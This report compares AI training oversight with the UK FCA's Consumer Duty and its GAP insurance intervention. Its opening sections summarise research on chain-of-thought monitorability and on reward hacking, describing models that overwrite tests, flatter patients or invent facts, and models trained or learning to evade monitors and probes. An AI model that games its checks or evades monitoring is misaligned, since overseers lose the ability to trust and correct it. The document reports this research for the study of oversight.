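Recent evidence suggests that monitoring is becoming less effective whether or not anyone scores the reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's stronger base models were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could improve a model's control over what it wrote in its reasoning. They expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent. The UK government's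 AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in its pre-release tests. In September, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra reasoned less in visible text than earlier models (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*).

This weakens the case for never scoring a model's written reasoning. If the reasoning will become less informative even when it isn't scored, developers may have to train models to keep it informative.

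### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, tried this. They made the reasoning a target, but rewarded it for how much it revealed about the output instead of how innocent it looked. The model makes $n$ attempts at each prompt. For attempt $i$, let $L_i$ be the length of the output, $p_i$ the probability the model gives to that output after the attempt's own reasoning, and $\bar p_i$ the average of the output's probabilities after each of the $n$ pieces of reasoning. The reward is

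$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_i}{\bar p_i}.$$

For example, suppose two attempts each produce a one-token output. If the first output has a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other attempt's, the average is 0.5 and the reward is $\log(0.9/0.5)$, or about 0.59. If the output is equally likely after either piece of reasoning, as when the reasoning is vague enough to precede any output, the reward is zero.

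The researchers also penalised the model for changing the outputs it produced after a given piece of reasoning, so that it couldn't easily earn the reward by giving its words new meanings. They tested the method on a model they had trained to pass visible coding tests while evading a monitor. The monitor caught 1.4% of the model's hacks before the new training and 37.4% after it, while false alarms rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding longer reasoning instead raised detection to only 3.9%.

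The monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks, so the method only partly fixes the problem. Anwar and colleagues also concede that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. But their method doesn't use any monitor's verdict, so it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other training methods, including one that used rewards from a monitor. All three could improve measured monitorability, though the amount varied between models and monitors. The damage in the OpenAI and Google runs therefore seems to have come specifically from punishing incriminating reasoning, not from training on the chain of thought in general.

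### Which penalties reduce hacking, and at what cost

A developer can also leave the reasoning unscored and penalise hacking in the model's output. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model, run without a chain of thought. They built three tasks with loopholes. The model could overwrite the tests in a coding task, agree with a patient's wrong guess in a medical chat, or pad a biography with invented facts. They ran each version of the training ten times with the data in different orders. Some of their monitors were language models that judged the output, and others were probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations.

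On the coding task, most runs with simple penalties still ended in hacking, and the models solved far fewer problems than one trained without the loophole. The monitors had been accurate before training, but their mistakes followed patterns that the model could learn. To show that these patterns mattered, the researchers built artificial monitors that took the correct verdicts and randomly flipped some of them. One that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as real monitors whose initial accuracy was equal or higher.

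The rewards help to explain what a penalty has to achieve. The model got 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. Let $q$ be the chance that the monitor is right and $s$ the chance that an honest attempt succeeds. The expected rewards are then

$$\text{hacking: } 3.5 - 3q, \qquad \text{honest work: } 0.5 + 3s - 3(1-q).$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $s = 0.35$, hacking earns 0.8 and honest work earns 1.25. If $q$ falls to 0.7, hacking earns 1.4 and honest work only 0.65. Training may not always settle on the option that earns more, but if the monitor's accuracy falls during training, an effective penalty can quickly become useless.

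The formula may also explain why easier problems helped, since a higher $s$ increases the expected reward for honest work. Without a monitor, all the runs on the hardest problem set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. Using easier problems requires no monitor, but it only works if they still teach the model what it needs to learn.

Light penalties did little to suppress hacking. Heavier ones suppressed more of it but gave the model a stronger incentive to evade the monitor. In the most extreme setting, 40% of runs collapsed, and the model returned only wrong answers. Dropping flagged attempts from the training data, instead of penalising them, kept the model from adapting its activations to the probes, although some hacking still went undetected. Dropping attempts didn't help when the monitor was a language model, but using a more capable judge did. With the strongest judge,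 the trained model solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% with the standard one.

Wong and colleagues then combined the best of these changes on the other two tasks, and set the monitors to flag more attempts, which also meant more false alarms. In the medical chat, the probe reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points and performance by 1.2, compared with no monitor. The judge reduced hacking by 23.2 points without lowering performance. Both reduced hacking to the nonzero level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, the judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points, but the probe reduced it by only 9.

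The researchers conclude that no method fully removed hacking without some effect on performance, and that monitoring is no substitute for careful design of training tasks. They studied one small model and loopholes they already knew about, but developers of larger models will often have to find the loopholes first.

### Whether approving actions or plans avoids the problem

Penalising bad reasoning is a form of process supervision, and it can fail in the same way as scoring answers. A model rewarded for passing tests may pass them without writing a working program. Similarly, a model penalised for suspicious reasoning may stop writing that reasoning but still cheat. Regulators face a similar problem when firms document procedures they don't follow. Process supervision is therefore safer only if the score depends on what the model does, and not just on how the model describes its actions.

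Supporters of process supervision can reply that it doesn't require scoring the chain of thought. An overseer can approve each action or plan, as in MONA, and leave the reasoning unscored so that it can be used to detect misbehaviour. If the overseer reliably recognises a harmful action, the model loses reward for taking it, however it reasons, and can avoid the penalty only by doing something else.

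Some experiments support this. In *hacktrace* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks without a penalty cheated in 95.9% of the attempts that passed. A strong penalty, based on a detector that read the model's activations as it wrote the code, cut this to 4.0%. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that a flat penalty for detected hacks kept hacking below 20% and preserved performance on the real task. But that penalty required knowing which attempts were hacks, and overseers often don't know this for the work that worries them most.

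Others doubt that approving actions is enough. When *hacktrace* used a weaker detector based on the words in the code, cheating returned to 46% of passing attempts. Wong's judges also scored only outputs, and the model learned to evade them. Scoring outputs may change the reasoning too, because the same weights produce both. Korbak and colleagues warn of this, and Redwood Research thinks it could plausibly matter more than OpenAI's accidental grading. Because a plan is itself writing, a model can get approval for a good one and then do something else, unless the overseer checks its actions against the plan or the system allows only the actions in it.

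Approving actions still seems the better choice, because it can stop the hack itself from earning reward, while a penalty on reasoning may only discourage the model from mentioning the hack. But it relies on the overseer to recognise bad actions, so the overseer needs some way to notice when that ability is failing. A second detector that plays no part in the reward can help. In the *hacktrace* run where cheating returned, a detector kept out of training flagged 96% of the cheating. Judges kept out of training helped less in the runs that Wong and colleagues checked, where the judge used in training lost 43% of its accuracy and three others lost between 30% and 34%.

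## How the UK Consumer Duty judges firms by customer outcomes

British regulators had tried to make financial firms think about results for customers long before the Consumer Duty. In 2006 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, set out six outcomes under an initiative called Treating Customers Fairly:

1. Customers can be confident that fair treatment is central to the firm's culture.
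2. Firms design products for particular groups of customers and sell to those groups.
3. Customers get clear information before, during and after a sale.
4. Any advice suits the customer's circumstances.
5. Products and service live up to what firms have led customers to expect.
6. Customers face no unreasonable barriers when they want to switch, claim or complain.

Only some of these are outcomes in the sense used here. The fifth and sixth describe what happens to customers, but the first is about a firm's culture and the second is mostly about how it designs and sells products. Firms had until the end of 2008 to show that they were consistently treating customers fairly, so they already had to consider what would count as evidence.

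The initiative rested on a broad principle, Principle 6, which requires a firm to pay due regard to its customers' interests and treat them fairly. In *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008), the legal scholar Julia Black examined the weaknesses of regulating by principles. Principles let firms choose how to comply, but firms afraid of choosing wrongly may all adopt the same cautious method. Firms won't take principles seriously unless the regulator enforces them, but if it enforces them too harshly, firms will want detailed rules back. Compliance staff also have to work out what to do to meet the principles, which can overload them. And the approach depends on trust between firms and the regulator, which it is supposed to help build. These problems arise with broad rules whether the rules concern processes or outcomes.

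By 2018 the FCA was consulting on whether its framework was adequate for the amount of harm in retail markets, according to Management Solutions' *Publication alert*. The Personal Finance Society's *Good Practice Guide* (2022), written for financial advisers, lists some of the reasons for a stronger duty. Firms needed to ask whether something was right, not only whether the regulations allowed it. The FCA needed to be able to act against firms that exploited gaps in the rules, and to put more emphasis on preventing harm. The FCA published the final rules in July 2022.

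The FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022) describes the Duty as a higher standard than Principle 6. A firm can pay due regard to customers' interests, as Principle 6 requires, and still do little about them, whereas under the Duty the FCA expects firms to act before anyone complains. The Duty also applies to more of the firms behind a product, so a company that designs an investment has obligations to the people who hold it, even if another firm sold it to them.

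### From one principle to detailed rules

The Duty begins with Principle 12, which requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". Three cross-cutting rules in *PRIN 2A The Consumer Duty*, a chapter of the FCA's rulebook, define what that involves.

First, a firm must act in good faith, which means dealing with customers honestly, openly and in line with their reasonable expectations. A firm would probably break this rule if it handled requests faster when speed benefited the firm than when it benefited the customer. Second, a firm must avoid causing foreseeable harm, meaning harm that a prudent firm acting reasonably could have predicted. Third, it must enable and support customers to pursue their financial objectives. A firm that gives no advice can normally assume the customer's objective is to use the product and get its full benefits.

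Principle 12 requires nothing beyond these three rules, so a firm that follows all three has met it, even if some of its customers do badly.

More detailed rules cover four areas, which the FCA calls the four outcomes. For each area, the table gives the question a firm must be able to answer from its monitoring, and an example of something going wrong.

| Outcome | What the firm must be able to tell | Example of a failure |
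|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Do customers buy products designed for their needs? | A firm sells a product widely to people it was not designed for |
| Price and value | Do products provide fair value? | Customers pay high charges because they don't understand the charging structure |
| Consumer understanding | Do customers have the right information to decide well and in time? | A firm buries key terms on pages that customers are unlikely to read |
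| Consumer support | Do customers get the support they need? | Customers wait much longer on the phone to cancel than to buy |

Despite the name, many of the rules in these areas prescribe a process. Before marketing a new product, for instance, a firm must complete an approval procedure that identifies the target market, assesses the risks to those customers and checks that the sales strategy suits them. A firm that skips the procedure breaks the rules even if its customers are satisfied.

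### Monitoring, reporting and putting things right

Under the FCA's *PRIN 2A.9 Monitoring of consumer outcomes*, firms must regularly monitor what customers get from their products, communications and support. They must use this monitoring to answer the four questions in the table, and to identify whether they have harmed any customers and whether some groups do worse than others with the same product.

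Suppose a travel insurer notices that customers over 70 abandon their claims twice as often as younger ones. It must have a way to find the root cause, which might be a form that demands hospital records within 14 days. It must then take appropriate action, such as allowing more time.

If the old deadline caused foreseeable harm, the insurer must also put things right for the customers who gave up, even if none of them complained. This may mean paying them redress. The insurer has to investigate, decide on an appropriate remedy, explain its decision and tell customers that they can complain if they disagree.

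At least once a year, the firm's board or equivalent must review and approve a report on customers' outcomes. The board must confirm whether it is satisfied that the firm is complying, agree what to do about any poor outcomes, and consider whether the firm's future strategy is consistent with the Duty. The FCA also expects pay and incentives to reflect the Duty, and warns that incentive schemes, such as bonuses for settling claims quickly, can harm customers.

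### Judging conduct by what a prudent firm would do

The FCA accepts that individual customers will not always get good outcomes. It judges a firm by what could reasonably be expected of a prudent firm in the same business with the same kind of customers, based on what the firm knew, or should have known, at the time. The test is objective, so a firm's belief that it acted reasonably is not enough. But a firm is not responsible for risks that are part of a product, such as a fall in the stock market, if it reasonably believed that the customer understood and accepted them.

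Suppose two firms sell the same share fund, which then loses 30% of its value. The first firm sold it to long-term savers who understood the risk. The second sold it to people who needed the money within a year to buy a house. All the customers lost the same percentage, but probably only the second firm broke the Duty. If the fund had risen by 30%, the second firm's customers would have been pleased, but the firm would still have sold them the wrong product.

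The Duty therefore combines oversight by outcomes with oversight by processes. The firm and the regulator use results to decide where to look, but whether the firm broke the rules depends on how it behaved. This protects firms from punishment for bad luck and stops them from relying on good luck. An outcome reward in AI training does neither. The drawback is that somebody has to decide what was reasonable, and firms can't always predict what the FCA will decide.

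### What counts as evidence of an outcome

Firms have to choose measures that suit their business, as the FCA doesn't prescribe a set. Its guidance suggests many sources, including cancellation rates, complaints and their causes, tests of whether customers understand a document, and mystery shopping, in which researchers pose as customers. It also suggests staff training records and compliance reports, which are process measures. The FCA recommends asking whether firms analyse outcomes in as much detail as sales.

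In the 2024 review that criticised insurers' board papers for counting finished product reviews, the FCA said firms should instead define the outcomes they are aiming for and choose ways to measure them. They should then use those measures to find poor outcomes, investigate and act, and measure again to see whether customers are better off. Some firms could show all of this, but few had clear evidence that monitoring had led directly to improvements.

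Some firms had put considerable effort into redesigning how they reviewed their communications, but only a few clearly monitored whether customers had the information they needed to make good decisions. Every firm had customer service targets, but some were too low to meet customers' reasonable expectations, so a firm could hit them and still provide poor service. Firms that compared groups of customers, such as by age or how long they had been with the firm, found differences and followed them up.

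The FCA requested these papers in December 2023, less than five months after the Duty took effect, so it is unsurprising that many firms' systems were unfinished. The review also examined only what boards read, so it did not measure what happened to customers. The FCA notes that inadequate monitoring does not necessarily lead to poor outcomes.

The problem persisted in a broader review that the FCA published in July 2026, based on board reports, information requests and a survey of 56 firms. Some firms still had only a general statement about good outcomes and had not defined what a good or bad outcome would look like when a customer joined, used the service or left. Without those definitions, a firm cannot tell whether the figures it collects show good or bad outcomes.

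Many firms also set thresholds that they could not properly explain. One had thresholds for complaints, client retention, the share of files that passed review, and customers' engagement with mortgage reviews, but could not consistently say what it had based them on. A firm that did this better started from its past performance, reviewed its targets at least once a year, and had managers challenge any that were too easy to meet.

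Some firms relied on late indicators, which reveal harm only after it has happened. For example, customers may not complain about a misleading exclusion in an insurance policy until they make a claim, perhaps years after buying the policy. Early indicators, such as customers misunderstanding the exclusion in a test, would let the firm change the wording before selling many policies.

The FCA also found firms that agreed on remedies without testing whether they worked. One firm had found that its live chats were unclear, its identity checks were slow and customers had to contact it repeatedly about the same problem. It agreed to train staff, clarify responsibilities and pass on difficult cases more effectively. Later evidence showed that it was still passing customers between agents and not always solving complex problems the first time. Someone checking only whether the firm had completed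 the agreed actions could have judged them a success.

Other firms used their data better. One studied the applicants it had rejected for high-risk products and found that some sales channels were sending it many people without enough income or savings. It ended two paid partnerships as a result. Another added a chat service to its app after customers asked for a more direct way to raise queries. Over six months, the average first response time fell from 22 hours to under 2 minutes, and the average time to resolve a query fell from 4 days to under 3 hours.

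Even so, a fast answer can be wrong, and staff can mark a query as resolved when the customer has merely given up.

Outcomes are also hard to compare when groups of customers are small. One firm combined all its vulnerable customers into a single figure because it had too few to separate those with poor health from those with money problems or difficult life events. The combined figure could hide a group that was doing badly, but if the firm had split the data, any differences between the groups might have been mostly due to chance. For groups that small, talking to the customers or reading their files may reveal more than a percentage would.

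The FCA mostly refers to "some" or "many" firms, so its review doesn't show how common each weakness is. But it found much the same weaknesses as the insurance review had, in a wider range of firms.

### Why complaints are a poor guide

In a separate survey of 38 firms, published on 10 July 2026 and summarised in the law firm CMS's *FCA Review*, the FCA criticised excessive reliance on complaints as a measure of customer outcomes. A firm that receives few complaints may still have customers who are doing badly. People who don't know that they are paying too much have no reason to complain, and others may decide that it isn't worth the effort. A rise in complaints can be a good sign if the firm has recently made it easier to complain.

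In the same survey, several firms could show that customers liked a change to a product, but not that it had improved customers' outcomes. In finance, customers can like a change that doesn't benefit them. For example, borrowers may welcome a lower monthly payment even if a longer term means they pay more interest overall.

### What reaches the board

The FCA has examined two years of board reports and published lessons from the first year in *Consumer Duty board reports* (2024) and from the second in April 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a legal blog, the second-year reports drew on a wider range of data, made more comparisons between groups of customers, and usually named the people responsible for improvements. Some still presented a lot of data without explaining whether it showed good or poor outcomes. Firms that relied on other companies to sell or run their products were often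 weak at monitoring what those companies' customers experienced.

Many boards also failed to record how they had challenged the reports, so the FCA could not easily tell whether directors had tested the evidence or merely approved it. Pearson, the FCA's head of consumer policy, writes in *Year 2 Consumer Duty Board Reports* that good reports help boards ask better questions and act quickly. The FCA wants boards to record those questions in their minutes. But minutes are a process measure, and a board that knows the regulator will read them can easily add a few challenging questions.

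### Paperwork, cost and uncertainty

Some critics think the FCA ends up supervising documents. The law firm Linklaters wrote in *On Consumer Duty, some inspiration* that many of the FCA's criticisms in an early review of retail banks were "about evidence, not conduct in itself", and it advised banks to "document, document, document!"

The criticism is partly right. In its reviews of monitoring, the FCA judged firms largely on their documents and their answers to its questions. A firm that treats customers well but keeps poor records could therefore do worse than one with mediocre service and excellent records. An outcome regime supervised this way can drift back towards process oversight, as monitoring becomes the new procedure that firms have to complete.

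The FCA argues that a firm without evidence can't know whether its products are working for customers. It has also tried to discourage firms from gathering evidence for its own sake, telling them that a new tool or checklist does not by itself show any improvement. It sometimes acts on results directly, as it did over GAP insurance, an add-on for car buyers that paid out only a small share of premiums in claims.

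The FCA also has stronger tools than reviews. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Consumer Duty View+* (2026), it had 11 open investigations that touched on the Duty in July 2026, six of them into home and travel insurance. In the Duty's first three years, it also used 30 "skilled person" reports, in which an independent expert examines a firm. These tools go deeper than a review of board papers, but they cover only a tiny fraction of the firms the FCA regulates.

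Cost is another common complaint. The Payments Association (2024), a trade body, told the FCA that its members had to provide the same evidence for several obligations. It argued that simpler cross-cutting rules would cut costs by reducing internal reporting. Trade bodies have an interest in lighter rules, but the FCA has since conceded part of the point. *CP26/23 Consumer Duty* (2026), an FCA consultation paper, acknowledged that firms in some areas were applying the Duty "more widely, and more intensively, than intended". The problem was worst in wholesale markets, where firms deal mainly with one another, and in long chains of firms between a product's designer and its customers.

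This is close to what Black predicted. When firms are unsure how much a broad principle requires, they may do more than necessary to be safe. The extra work doesn't necessarily help customers, because a firm at the far end of the chain may spend time collecting data it can't use for their benefit.

The FCA proposes to limit the Duty to business with customers who usually live in the UK, subject to some exceptions. The proposals would let firms rely on information from other firms in the chain without having to oversee those firms' compliance, and would focus each firm's monitoring on its own role. Firms could also make the board report part of their existing arrangements. The consultation closed in September 2026, and the FCA expects to make any new rules in early 2027.

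The FCA's *Consumer Duty requirements review* lists other changes already in place, such as simpler insurance rules and the removal of references to Treating Customers Fairly from the rulebook. But the FCA decided against broader reviews of some other requirements, including its product governance rules. It has also said that a few well-chosen indicators can be enough for small firms, without complex systems or large teams.

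It is harder to reduce uncertainty without adding detail. Each time the FCA publishes examples of good and poor practice, firms learn more about what it expects, but they may also treat the examples as a checklist. Linklaters, for example, turned the findings on retail banks into a list of points for other banks to consider. The FCA tells firms that other approaches may work equally well, but copying a method it has praised is safer than inventing one.

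### Whether customers are better off

No published evaluation appears to have measured the Duty's overall effect on customers. The FCA reports positive changes in firms' conduct and in consumer confidence since 2023, but these changes don't show how much the Duty contributed.

The available figures for insurance are discouraging. In Insurance Times, a trade publication, the research firm Insurance DataLab compared average figures on complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service from before and after the Duty took effect. The Ombudsman settles disputes between customers and financial firms.

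| Type of insurance | New complaints per quarter, before | New complaints per quarter, after | Upheld, before | Upheld, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 1,884 | 2,193 | 32% | 39% |
| Motor | about 2,780 | 3,646 | under 30% | 40% |
| Travel | 779 | 871 | 39% | just over 40% |

The share of complaints upheld is more informative than the number of complaints, because the ombudsman, an independent body, has decided that the customer was right. For home insurance, the two figures together suggest that the ombudsman went from upholding about 600 complaints a quarter to about 850. Firms also handled complaints more slowly, with the share closed within three days falling from 49% to 45%.

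These figures don't show that the Duty made things worse, or even that it failed. Insurance DataLab's co-founder points out that many of the complaints concern policies sold before the Duty began. Bad weather or rising repair costs could also have led to more disputes over claims. The Duty might even have increased the share of complaints upheld by letting customers hold firms to a higher standard. People who take a dispute to the ombudsman are a small and unusual group, so their experience may be a poor guide to that of most policyholders.

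A convincing evaluation would need to estimate what would have happened without the Duty. That is difficult because the rules applied to nearly every retail firm from the same day. However, the Duty did not cover closed products, which firms no longer sell but some customers still hold, until July 2024, so researchers could check whether outcomes improved sooner for products still on sale. They would have to allow for differences between the two groups, since closed products tend to be older, and for firms that started improving their closed products before the deadline.

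## Harms that showed in outcome data although process rules were followed

A few insurance products have a much longer record than the Duty, long enough to test the main argument for watching outcomes. That argument has four premises:

1. No regulator can write rules that anticipate every way of harming customers.
2. When the rules miss a harm, it still shows in the results that customers get.
3. The regulator can measure those results.
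4. The regulator can trace bad results to something that firms do and could change.

If all four hold, a regulator that measures outcomes will find harms that process rules miss. Rules clearly can't anticipate everything, but harm can also persist because firms break the rules or the regulator doesn't enforce them. The best test is therefore a product that kept harming customers while firms followed rules written specifically to prevent that harm. Guaranteed asset protection (GAP) insurance comes close to being such a product.

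### An insurance that rarely paid

Suppose a driver buys a car for £20,000 and a thief steals it two years later. By then the car is worth £13,000, so that is what the motor insurer pays. GAP insurance covers the other £7,000, which matters most to someone who still owes more than £13,000 on the car loan. Car dealers often offer it as an add-on, but drivers can also buy it as stand-alone cover.

The FCA's *General insurance add-ons* (2014), its first market study, had already shown that add-on GAP insurance was poor value. Between 2008 and 2012, insurers paid out an average of 10% of the premiums in claims. The share was 52% for add-on travel insurance and about 64% for personal insurance as a whole.

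Insurers made little money from GAP. For one group of three-year policies, customers paid more than £360 and the insurer received £44. The rest went to tax and to the dealers and other firms that sold the policies. On the limited data available, sellers of add-on GAP had an average profit margin of 62%. They could charge so much because their customers were thinking about the car. Of those who bought the add-on, 59% had not considered it before the day they bought it, and almost half didn't know they could buy it anywhere else.

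The FCA estimated the cost to customers by calculating what they would have paid for the same claims at a higher ratio. Add-on sales came to £152 million a year, so claims were about £15 million. At a ratio of 30%, customers would have paid about £51 million, saving roughly £100 million. At 50%, they would have saved £121 million. The most cautious estimate, in which no price could fall by more than half, was a saving of £76 million.

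A claims ratio can make a product look worse than it is. Customers may value peace of mind even if they never claim, and a dealer who earns a large commission on the insurance may sell the car for less. The FCA recognised both points but thought dealers were very unlikely to pass all of the commission back to customers. Selling costs don't explain much of the price. One firm estimated that selling an add-on priced at £50 to £60 cost it about £1 extra.

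### Two days to think it over

The FCA considered banning dealers from selling GAP alongside the car, but it expected a pause in the sale to do more for competition. Extended warranties for electrical goods were an encouraging precedent. After the Competition Commission required changes in 2005 to how shops sold these warranties, prices fell and the claims ratio rose from about 20% to 50%.

From September 2015, dealers had to give customers set information about GAP, including that they could buy it elsewhere. Dealers then had to wait two clear days before completing the sale, unless the customer chose to return and complete it the day after the offer. Both were process rules, and neither limited the price.

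Brauner, Charles and colleagues (2018), in *An evaluation of our guaranteed asset protection insurance intervention*, estimated the effect of the rules. They work for the FCA, so the regulator was assessing its own rules, though an outside academic reviewed the study. They compared add-on GAP with cover for tyres and wheels, a similar add-on that the new rules did not affect. Sales of the two had followed similar trends before 2015, so a later difference probably came from the rules.

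| | What the FCA had expected | What the evaluation found |
|---|---|---|
| Add-on sales | 10% to 32.5% lower | 16% to 23% lower |
| Add-on prices | Up to 17% lower | 2% to 3% lower |
| Stand-alone share of all GAP sales | 33% to 40% | 8%, up from 6% |

The rules did some good. The share of add-on buyers who shopped around rose from 17% in a 2014 survey to 45% in 2018. Brauner and colleagues estimated that customers gained £26 million to £28 million a year, while firms' running costs were about £1.4 million.

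But most who changed their minds seem to have bought no GAP insurance. At most 13% of the lost add-on sales moved to stand-alone sellers, so dealers faced little new competition. Dealers kept 58% of the add-on price before the rules and 56% afterwards. Over two years the average add-on price rose from £375 to £387, after adjusting for inflation, while the stand-alone price fell from £186 to £162. The customers who still bought from dealers were probably the ones most willing to pay.

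The evidence that dealers followed the rules is good but not conclusive. Brauner and colleagues looked at sale dates, a customer survey and what FCA supervisors knew, and found no sign of widespread non-compliance. However, 63% of add-on buyers thought they had completed the purchase on the day the dealer first mentioned it. Some dealers may have ignored the purpose of the pause, and some customers may have remembered the day they decided to buy rather than the day they signed.

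The GAP case therefore supports a slightly different claim from the first premise. The FCA had foreseen and measured the harm before writing the rules, but it couldn't predict whether the steps it prescribed would fix the problem. It needed data on sales and prices to find out that they mostly hadn't. That uncertainty seems a stronger reason to watch outcomes than the possibility of an unforeseen harm, because it applies to any process rule, however carefully designed.

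### From the data to a pause in sales

From October 2021, new rules required insurers to assess whether each product gave fair value. The FCA was also collecting "value measures" for each type of insurance, including how often customers claimed, how many claims insurers accepted, the average payout and the claims ratio.

The FCA's letter to GAP insurers, *Concerns about the value of Guaranteed Asset Protection (‘GAP’) insurance* (September 2023), gives an average premium of £330 for 2022. Only 1.5% of policyholders claimed that year, and the average payout was £608. A customer who paid £330 could therefore expect about £9 a year in claims, or £27 over a typical three-year policy. Across the GAP market, insurers paid out 6.3% of premiums. The median for the 34 products in the data was 35%, and the figure for motor insurance was 65%. Commissions could take more than 70p of every £1 customers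 paid.

The FCA gave each insurer seven days to send its existing assessment of the product's value and 30 days to propose improvements. It wanted to see how firms had satisfied themselves that the product was fair, according to its *Information on GAP policies* (2024). The replies did not satisfy the FCA, and in February 2024 six insurers with about 80% of the market agreed to stop selling GAP until they could show that it gave fair value.

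The FCA tried to keep some cover on sale throughout. According to the Complaints Commissioner (2026), an official who reviews complaints about the regulator, the FCA let seven smaller insurers continue for a time, provided they didn't take on the larger firms' distributors. It extended the smaller insurers' deadline twice because none of the larger ones had yet satisfied the regulator. By 9 May the FCA knew that one of the larger firms would need three to four weeks to resume sales after getting permission.

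The FCA could have given the smaller firms another four weeks, or let everyone sell for four weeks. Either would have kept cover available, but customers would have kept buying policies that had not passed the test. The FCA instead decided to stop the smaller firms on 14 May, knowing that nobody could buy GAP insurance for an estimated three to four weeks. Since drivers can often buy it only within about 90 days of getting the car, some may have been unable to buy it at all.

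The Commissioner found this decision reasonable, but criticised how the FCA handled the gap. On 24 May the FCA named four insurers that could resume sales and announced that much of the market was "now able to restart sales", although it knew that none of the four was ready. The FCA maintains that the statement was factually correct. It also never checked when sales resumed, so it doesn't know how long drivers went without this cover. It said it had received very little feedback about harm, but this is weak evidence. The FCA tells firms that rely on complaints the same thing.

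The insurers that restarted did so with "materially lower levels of commission", according to the FCA. This is the clearest sign that customers got a better deal, because commission was the part of the price that had made the product such poor value.

### How the ratio passed 100%

Taken alone, the claims ratio would suggest that GAP insurance had become very generous. According to the FCA, the ratio for stand-alone cover rose from 7% in 2022 to 22% in 2023 and 104% in 2024, then fell to 53% in 2025.

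This happens because the ratio divides the claims insurers pay this year, including those on policies sold in earlier years, by the premiums for policies they sell this year. When sales stop, the premiums stop at once, but insurers keep paying claims on earlier policies.

Suppose an insurer sells £30 million of three-year policies every year. Each year's policies pay out 6% of their premiums in total, spread evenly over the three years. A pause then cuts sales to £1 million for a year, before they recover to £3 million. The table compares an insurer that changes nothing with one whose policies sold after the pause pay out 30% of premiums.

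| Year | Premiums | Ratio if nothing changes | Ratio if new policies pay out 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | £30m | 6% | 6% |
| Pause | £1m | 122% | 122% |
| First year after | £3m | 23% | 31% |
| Second year after | £3m | 5% | 21% |
| Third year after | £3m | 6% | 30% |

During the pause, the ratio becomes twenty times as high, even though claims fall from £1.8 million to £1.22 million and no customer gets a better deal. In the first year after the pause, the two insurers' ratios are fairly close, although new customers of one will get back five times as much as new customers of the other. From the first year to the second, the second insurer's improvement looks like a decline. The ratio is accurate for both insurers only in the third year.

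The real figure of 53% for 2025 is equally hard to interpret. It probably reflects both better terms on new policies and claims on old ones, and the published ratio doesn't separate the two. In an appendix to its 2023 letter, the FCA warned that the ratio could make a product with shrinking sales look better than it was. In *General insurance value measures data 2024*, it said that the GAP figures were "not representative of value or product performance". It left GAP out when it compared the ratios of different products in the 2025 data, and said that the 2025 GAP figures might not be representative yet either.

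A better method is to follow the policies sold in a given period and compare their claims with their own premiums. Brauner and colleagues did this for the first 12 months of each policy. The ratio of claims to premiums for add-on GAP was 2.5% for policies sold in the year before the 2015 rules and 3.1% for those sold in the year after. These figures are low partly because they cover only one year, and 98% of GAP policies last three years or more. The method's drawback is that the full result isn't known until the policies end, which will be 2027 for three-year policies bought when sales resumed in mid-2024.

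So the regulator can measure the results, but only slowly, and it sometimes needs a different figure from the one it already publishes. It also depends on data that the firms report themselves. Before publishing the 2025 data, the FCA queried the figures of 35 firms, and about half sent corrections.

The estimated benefit has a similar problem. In a 2024 speech, *Taking the leap on the Consumer Duty*, Mills, a senior FCA official, said the changes to GAP would save customers around £70 million. In the calculation, published in *Information on GAP Insurance* (2024), the FCA took the £308.4 million of premiums from 2022 and assumed the ratio would rise from 6.26% to about 30%. The difference, 23.74% of premiums, comes to £73.2 million.

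The £70 million forecast would be right if customers went on paying the same premiums and received much more in claims. But insurers restarted sales by cutting commissions, which should lower prices instead. If prices fell until the same claims made up 30% of premiums, the method the FCA used in 2014, customers would save about £244 million. Both figures also assume that people buy as much GAP insurance as they did in 2022, but sales have since collapsed. Nobody has yet shown that customers saved the £70 million.

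### What the data did and what the rules did

The FCA had known from outcome data since 2014 that add-on GAP paid out about a tenth of its premiums, but it did not stop the sales until nearly ten years later. The pause is therefore not a clear success for the Consumer Duty, even though the Duty had come into force less than two months before the FCA's letter.

New rules account for part of the delay. In the letter, the FCA argued that the commissions breached seven provisions of its rules on designing and reviewing insurance products. The strengthened version of those rules dates from October 2021, before the Duty. The FCA also cited the Duty and its expectations of firms under it, so both played a role, but the older rules might have been enough.

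The FCA already had the power to act before 2021. In the 2014 study it referred to its "own extensive powers", and it could have pursued the ban on selling GAP alongside the car, but it preferred to help customers shop around. The later rules mainly shifted the burden of proof to insurers. In 2015 the FCA had to design a remedy and hope that competition would bring prices down. By 2023 it could ask each insurer to justify the value of its product, and press those that failed to do so to stop selling it. It did this without naming an acceptable price, and Mills insisted that setting prices was not the FCA's role.

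Good data are therefore of limited use to customers until the regulator can and will act on them. New rules may not help past customers either. The Financial Ombudsman Service explained in a decision on one GAP complaint that the Duty does not apply to events before it came into force.

The fourth premise, that the regulator can trace bad results to firms' conduct, was hard to satisfy. Dealers took most of the money from add-on sales, while insurers made modest profits, so one person complained that the FCA should have acted only against dealers. The Complaints Commissioner (2026) did not uphold the complaint. The FCA said it had found poor value in every sales channel and that dealing with the insurers was the most effective way to fix it. An insurer can refuse to supply a dealer who wants 70% of the price, but one that did so alone might lose the business to a rival, which may be why the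 FCA wanted the whole market to change at about the same time.

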